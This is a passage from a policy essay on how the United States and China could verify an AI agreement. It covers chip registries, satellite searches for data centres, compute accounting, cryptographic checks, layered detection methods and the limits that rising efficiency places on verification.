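Silence is also uninformative when an organisation is silent about everything. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the directive's review process for "any particular weapon system". The spokesperson would have given the same answer about a weapon that had passed the review and one that had never been reviewed. If the Pentagon published the number of weapons it reviewed and rejected each year, without naming them, a year with no figures would be cause for concern. The reported order that silenced CAISI in June deserves more attention than the Pentagon's silence because CAISI had previously published its evaluations.

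## What could be checked about AI today

Daley's example of an AI agreement, in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size, is a useful test of what outsiders could verify. A training run is the long calculation that produces a model, and developers measure its size in operations, the individual sums that the chips perform. Suppose the two governments set the threshold at 10^25 operations, a figure the European Union already uses to pick out the models that carry extra duties. Analysts often count chips in units of the H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. In practice an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so:

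days needed = 10^25 ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400)

With 10,000 chips, a run at the threshold takes about 29 days.

A declaration alone would be one more unsupported statement. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) states that self-reporting does not replace outside verification. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe three ways a state could cheat. It could misdescribe a run it declared, leave out a run on chips that others know about, or use chips that nobody else knows about. A state that cheats will choose the method least likely to be caught, so the system is about as reliable as its check on that method.

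### Counting chips from the factory

AI chips are easier to count than most things in AI because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number of plants producing leading AI chips at fewer than 20. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the plant, and a registry could track its owner and data centre. Other inspectors would visit the data centre and compare a random sample of chips with the registry. Cameras and guarded exits, like those the Americans used at the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, would show whether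 any chips left later.

Scher and Thiergart rate both the registry and the physical counts as highly feasible within a year, meaning that nobody would have to invent anything important. But they made these ratings in November 2024, have low confidence in most of them, and assume that governments would be as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The ratings are more useful for ranking the tools than for predicting when they will be ready.

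Public information already allows a partial count of advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research group that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. If those million chips were as fast as H100s, one per cent of them could finish a training run at the threshold in a month.

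The count would also depend on cooperation that neither Washington nor Beijing can take for granted. Most of the production records belong to companies in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and Europe, so China would have to trust those records. China would also have to admit inspectors to its own chip plants. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether the technology could work, not how the two governments would check each other's enforcement.

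A server could eventually check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Since light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, a chip that answers within one millisecond must be no more than 150 kilometres away. The method works only if each chip holds a secret key that nobody can copy. Scher and Thiergart rate it as highly feasible in two to four years, but they doubt that existing chips protect their keys well enough against a government.

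A full registry would show a rival how much computing power a country has and where it is, which might help the rival choose targets in a war. Baker and colleagues think governments could tolerate this, because the information is worth less than the AI models themselves and because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Locating hardware by signal would reveal less, because it gives only a rough area.

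### Finding the data centres

Outsiders can look for large data centres without anyone's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) therefore classes such searches as national technical means, separate from inspections, which need the other country's consent, and from methods that need special hardware. In satellite images, the clearest sign of a data centre is its cooling equipment.

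Epoch used satellite images, building permits and company documents to locate facilities that hold about three million of the 20.2 million chips, or 15%. It searched only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so an intelligence agency would surely find more. Still, it seems easier to learn from public records who bought chips than where the buyers installed them.

How well this works depends on the size of the site. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings with the formula above, for sites that nobody has tried to hide.

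| Size in H100 chips | Power needed | Time to finish a run of 10^25 operations | Can outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 to 130 megawatts | 3 days | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 1 month | Mostly, by satellite |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 10 months | Much harder, because the cooling looks ordinary |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 8 years | Not from the outside |

The limit of 10,000 chips comes from a single test of a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a more thorough search might find smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

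A satellite can't show whether a data centre is training AI or storing bank records. A 2023 estimate, probably too low, put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. Electricity records could help, because AI chips draw power steadily day and night, but so do aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines. Inspectors would need help from the inspected country's power companies to use these records, which would also reveal a good deal about its factories.

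### Checking what the declared chips do

Suppose inspectors have confirmed that a site holds 10,000 H100s. In 90 days these chips can perform about 3.1 × 10^25 operations, enough for three runs above the threshold. The operator therefore logs every job, and inspectors confirm enough of the log to show that too little computing is left for an undeclared run above the threshold. Confirming jobs worth 2.5 × 10^25 operations would leave only 0.6 × 10^25, which is below the threshold, but confirming only 1.5 × 10^25 would leave enough for an undeclared run.

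This method, known as compute accounting, is harder in practice. Data centres in different places can increasingly work on the same run, so inspectors have to add up the leftover computing time at all of them. Chips also often repeat calculations to save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a job logged as 10^25 operations might have used 1.5 × 10^25, so an honest operator could appear to have computing time it cannot explain.

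Inspectors also need to know that the log is true, and the main proposal for checking it is to repeat parts of the work. The operator saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the data and code. A smaller data centre that both governments trust then repeats a few short stretches and checks that each one leads from one saved copy to the next. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which devices on the network cables record what passes between the chips. The operator has to commit to its records before it learns which ones the inspectors will choose, so it cannot change them afterwards.

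Choosing log entries at random keeps the amount of work that inspectors must repeat small. If 5% of the entries were false, and inspectors always recognised a false entry when they repeated the work, 50 checks would have a 92% chance of catching at least one. That chance would be about the same for a log of a thousand entries or a million.

Scher and Thiergart give both the repetition of work and the trusted data centre a medium rating, and estimate that the first needs one to five years of development and the second one to six. They consider it unclear whether the method would work against a government determined to cheat. The data centre is difficult because each side would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with its chips, and every maker of those chips answers to some government.

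This step would also reveal the most, because a training record contains the model, the data and the code, which are a developer's most valuable secrets and may be military secrets too. Cryptography offers a partial solution. One party can run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is correct without showing the data, according to an article in Lawfare. Some AI chips already have a similar feature called Confidential Computing. Both parties examine a program in advance and submit their information in encrypted form. The chip then runs the program and outputs only the result, which could be a single "pass" or "fail".

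Britain's AI Security Institute used Confidential Computing in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, to run safety tests on AI while keeping both the tests and the model private. The pilot demonstrated the method, but everyone involved wanted it to succeed. Baker and colleagues expect that capable attackers could break existing versions of Confidential Computing. Under an arms-control agreement, the attacker might own the building that houses the hardware.

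Some methods would reveal less because they do not involve reading code. Researchers have identified what chips were doing from their power use and network traffic, but not in cases where the operator was trying to mislead them. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting inspectors see the code once, while they measure the chips doing permitted work. After that, the inspectors would check only that later measurements were similar to the first ones.

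Scher and Thiergart also propose dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Each group could still run a model that answers users' questions in text, but the groups could not easily combine for a large training run. Inspectors could confirm the arrangement by inspecting the cables and leaving cameras in place. Scher and Thiergart rate this as highly feasible in one to two years, so it is one of the better options if governments need something soon. But it would probably prevent the chips from producing images or video, and new training methods that need less communication could make the arrangement useless.

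The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack and colleagues, is more optimistic about the prospects, despite deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It concludes that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes needs simple verification devices installed in data centres, and a data centre that both sides have verified and can use to run private computations. Neither exists yet at the necessary scale.

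### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues drew on published research and 18 expert interviews to design six layers of verification. Each layer is a set of similar methods that, if complete, could check the whole agreement without the others.

| Layer | How it would help to check the rule | How ready it was in mid-2025 | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips keep signed records of their work | Some features are common, but probably not secure enough | Models, data and code, unless the analysis is sealed |
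| Network taps | Devices record the data passing between chips | Needs new devices and untested analysis | The same |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how hard the chips worked | Needs new devices and untested analysis | When and how intensively a laboratory works |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report false or missing declarations | Could start soon | Anything the staff know, unless the rules are narrow |
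| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Could start soon | The same |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepts look for undeclared work | Already in use | Whatever the agency can collect |

The layers that depend on people are the most available and the hardest to assess. A secret training run on 10,000 chips needs engineers, electricians and managers, and any of them might report it. But whistleblowers have to believe that they and their families will be safe, which is hard for someone in a military laboratory in either country. A government that learns of a violation from a spy may be unable to show other countries its evidence, a problem the United States has often had with its compliance report.

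The technical layers would give firmer evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until researchers make substantial progress. They recommend pilot projects and tests in which experts try to defeat the equipment. They found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, which is encouraging, but a plausible answer on paper is much weaker evidence than a device that has survived an attack by a foreign intelligence service.

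### Looking for undeclared chips

Even a perfect check of declared chips is of little use if a state has others hidden elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that the proposals focus most on chips inspectors already know about and less on finding the rest. They argue that finding hidden chips is the part most likely to fail.

Tracking chips from the factory keeps new chips from disappearing, so inspectors mainly need to search for those a state already had when the agreement began. This is a good reason to start a registry early, since every year without one adds more chips whose location is uncertain. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to relying on finding secret buildings.

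Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. This gap is serious if the threshold is 10^25 operations, because a site with 10,000 chips could finish an undeclared run of that size in a month, and one with 100,000 could do it in three days.

A higher threshold would give spies and whistleblowers much more time to notice a forbidden run. At 10^27 operations, a site with 10,000 chips would need about eight years, and one with 100,000 would need more than nine months. But the rule would then not cover smaller runs, including some that might produce dangerous models. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that limit training. One would forbid runs above 10^24 operations, another above 10^25, and two above 10^27. The strictest would monitor groups of as few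 as 16 H100s, which no satellite could find.

### What happens when methods are combined

Imperfect detection methods can be much more effective in combination. Suppose a satellite search, a whistleblower programme and an intelligence service each have a 40% chance of finding a hidden data centre. If their chances are independent, the probability that all three miss it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. The chance that at least one finds it is therefore about 78%. This is more than the 67% needed to deter the state in the earlier example, which would gain 10 by cheating and lose 5 if caught.

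The methods may fail together, however. Suppose half of all secret sites cannot be found by any of the three methods, perhaps because a few trusted military officers run them inside existing bases. If each method finds 80% of the other half, it still finds 40% overall. Together the three find only about 50%, and a fourth method with the same blind spot would barely help. Choosing methods that fail for different reasons matters more than having many of them.

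Combining verification methods also helps only against the kind of cheating they all look for. If inspectors have a 78% chance of finding a hidden site but only a 20% chance of noticing an undeclared run at a known one, a state that wants to cheat will use the known site.

Each added method also produces false alarms. If three independent methods each wrongly accuse an honest state 5% of the time, at least one will do so about 14% of the time. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest a graduated response to ambiguous evidence. The other government could first ask for an explanation, then request a closer inspection of one site, then demand that some chips be paused, and impose partial penalties only after that.

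### Turning goals into claims that inspectors can check

American and Chinese researchers have begun to work on these questions together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) draw on past cooperation to explore what the two countries could and could not verify together. They then discuss how to turn broad goals into claims that someone can check, a step that diplomats have so far skipped. For example, "AI should be safe" could become "This company declared every training run above 10^25 operations in 2026."

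They discuss three approaches to checking claims, which they regard as complementary:

- **Oversight-based verification** most naturally covers people who examine what an organisation does, such as inspectors, auditors and whistleblowers.
- **Proof-based verification** would include the repetition of training work and cryptographic proofs, where the evidence can be checked without trusting whoever supplied it.
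- **Infrastructure-based verification** would rely on the chips, cables and buildings themselves, through security features, network taps or limits on connections.

For the declaration rule, a government could begin with oversight, because inspectors and interviews need little new technology, and add proof and infrastructure as they became reliable. Shih and colleagues say the mechanisms differ in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing. They also want the two countries to develop the tools in a way both trust, which matters because neither would install a device that only the other had designed.

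The paper commits neither government to anything, but there are other signs of interest in verification in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that AI systems can keep records of which model ran and what it did that reveal any later tampering, and that developers should not be the only ones who hold these records. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. Neither government's account of the September summit mentioned verification.

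### Which promises can be checked?

The same tools suit some promises much better than others.

| Promise | What outsiders could check | What would remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Declare large training runs | Numbers of chips, large sites and, with new tools, the work of declared chips | Work at undeclared sites |
| Limit the size of data centres | Buildings, power use and chips on site | Whether several smaller sites work as one |
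| Test models before release | Whether an agreed test was run on the model that users received | Dangers that the test does not measure |
| Report dangerous incidents | Incidents that harm outsiders or that staff disclose | Incidents that stay inside a company |
| Keep humans in control of nuclear launch | Published policy and some military exercises | The software in the command system |
| Keep a human involved in all military decisions | Published rules, training and some communications links | Whether anyone approved a particular strike |

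Chips with the right security features could help check a promise to test models. Such a chip could compute a short digital fingerprint of the model during the test and again after its release. If the two fingerprints match, the model that passed is the one people are using. Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready in one to four years. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, lists a claim of this kind among those its tools could support. Amodo has an interest in the success of such tools because it builds them, but it says it needs companies and governments to tell it which claims matter most. The test itself is a harder problem, because researchers still cannot measure many dangerous abilities reliably, and a fingerprint shows only that the model passed, even if the test was poor.

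The pledge on military decisions would be very hard to check, because a weapon in the field needs few chips. Baker and colleagues note that small-scale AI, which their methods do not cover, may be enough for narrow military uses. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expects detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons to face severe political obstacles.

It might be possible to build a weapon with a sealed recorder that logs every human approval. But the recorder would also hold targets and tactics, so no army would willingly give it to an enemy. Even a perfect record would show only that an officer pressed a button, not whether the officer had two seconds or ten minutes to decide, or ever refused what the machine proposed.

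A country's own institutions are better placed to check this promise. A legislature could demand test results, and a military inspector could read the logs. Outsiders would still have to decide how far to trust the legislature or the inspector, but a foreign government can at least see whether such bodies exist and whether they sometimes criticise the army.

The two governments could also replace the general pledge with narrower, more visible commitments, such as the rules for uncrewed ships that Scharre and Lamberth suggest or a limit on the computing power of military data centres. Neither would guarantee that a human was involved in every decision, but each would give an inspector or a radar operator something to look for.

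### Is there anything to count?

The hardware that produces the most advanced AI models can be counted, as battleships and missiles can. Public researchers with no power to inspect have identified the owners of more than three quarters of the world's AI chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, Mauricio Baker's earlier study, had already concluded that inspectors could manage this kind of work if governments prepared for it. Opponents of AI agreements often argue that AI offers nothing to count, which is true of a finished model, since anyone can copy it in an afternoon.

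The better objection is that the count will become less informative each year, because of the efficiency gains Daley describes and because each new generation of chips does more work with the same power. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that now needs 10,000 H100s for a month would need about 120 after four years. According to the table of data centres, satellites can usually find a site with 10,000 H100s but cannot find one with 120.

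Koopmanschap and Barten largely accept this. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first, as the amount of computing needed shrinks. Tracking chips from the factory and monitoring declared ones should work for longer, because inspectors deal with each chip individually, but the cost will rise as more companies and countries become able to break the rule. Chips in circulation before tracking began, and ordinary computer chips that become good enough for AI, would still be a problem.

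Baker and colleagues reply that verification cannot prevent a particular ability from eventually spreading, and does not need to. Developers of the most advanced models have responded to greater efficiency by building larger systems rather than using fewer chips. Inspectors could therefore keep monitoring the most advanced models, where new abilities appear first, and governments could use the warning to prepare defences before those abilities spread. If governments needed more time, they could also limit chip production, at considerable economic cost.

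How much this reply helps depends on the agreement's purpose. If the United States and China want early warning of each other's most powerful models, they can keep the threshold where it is or raise it as training runs grow, and it should remain possible to count large runs for years. If they want to stop anyone from training a model that can help design a biological weapon, they will have to lower the threshold every year until it covers sites that nobody can find.

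In the second case, slow preparation would be especially damaging. Scher and Thiergart's longest estimate for the trusted data centre is six years. At the rate in the example, a model that takes 10,000 chips a month today would take about 14 chips by then.
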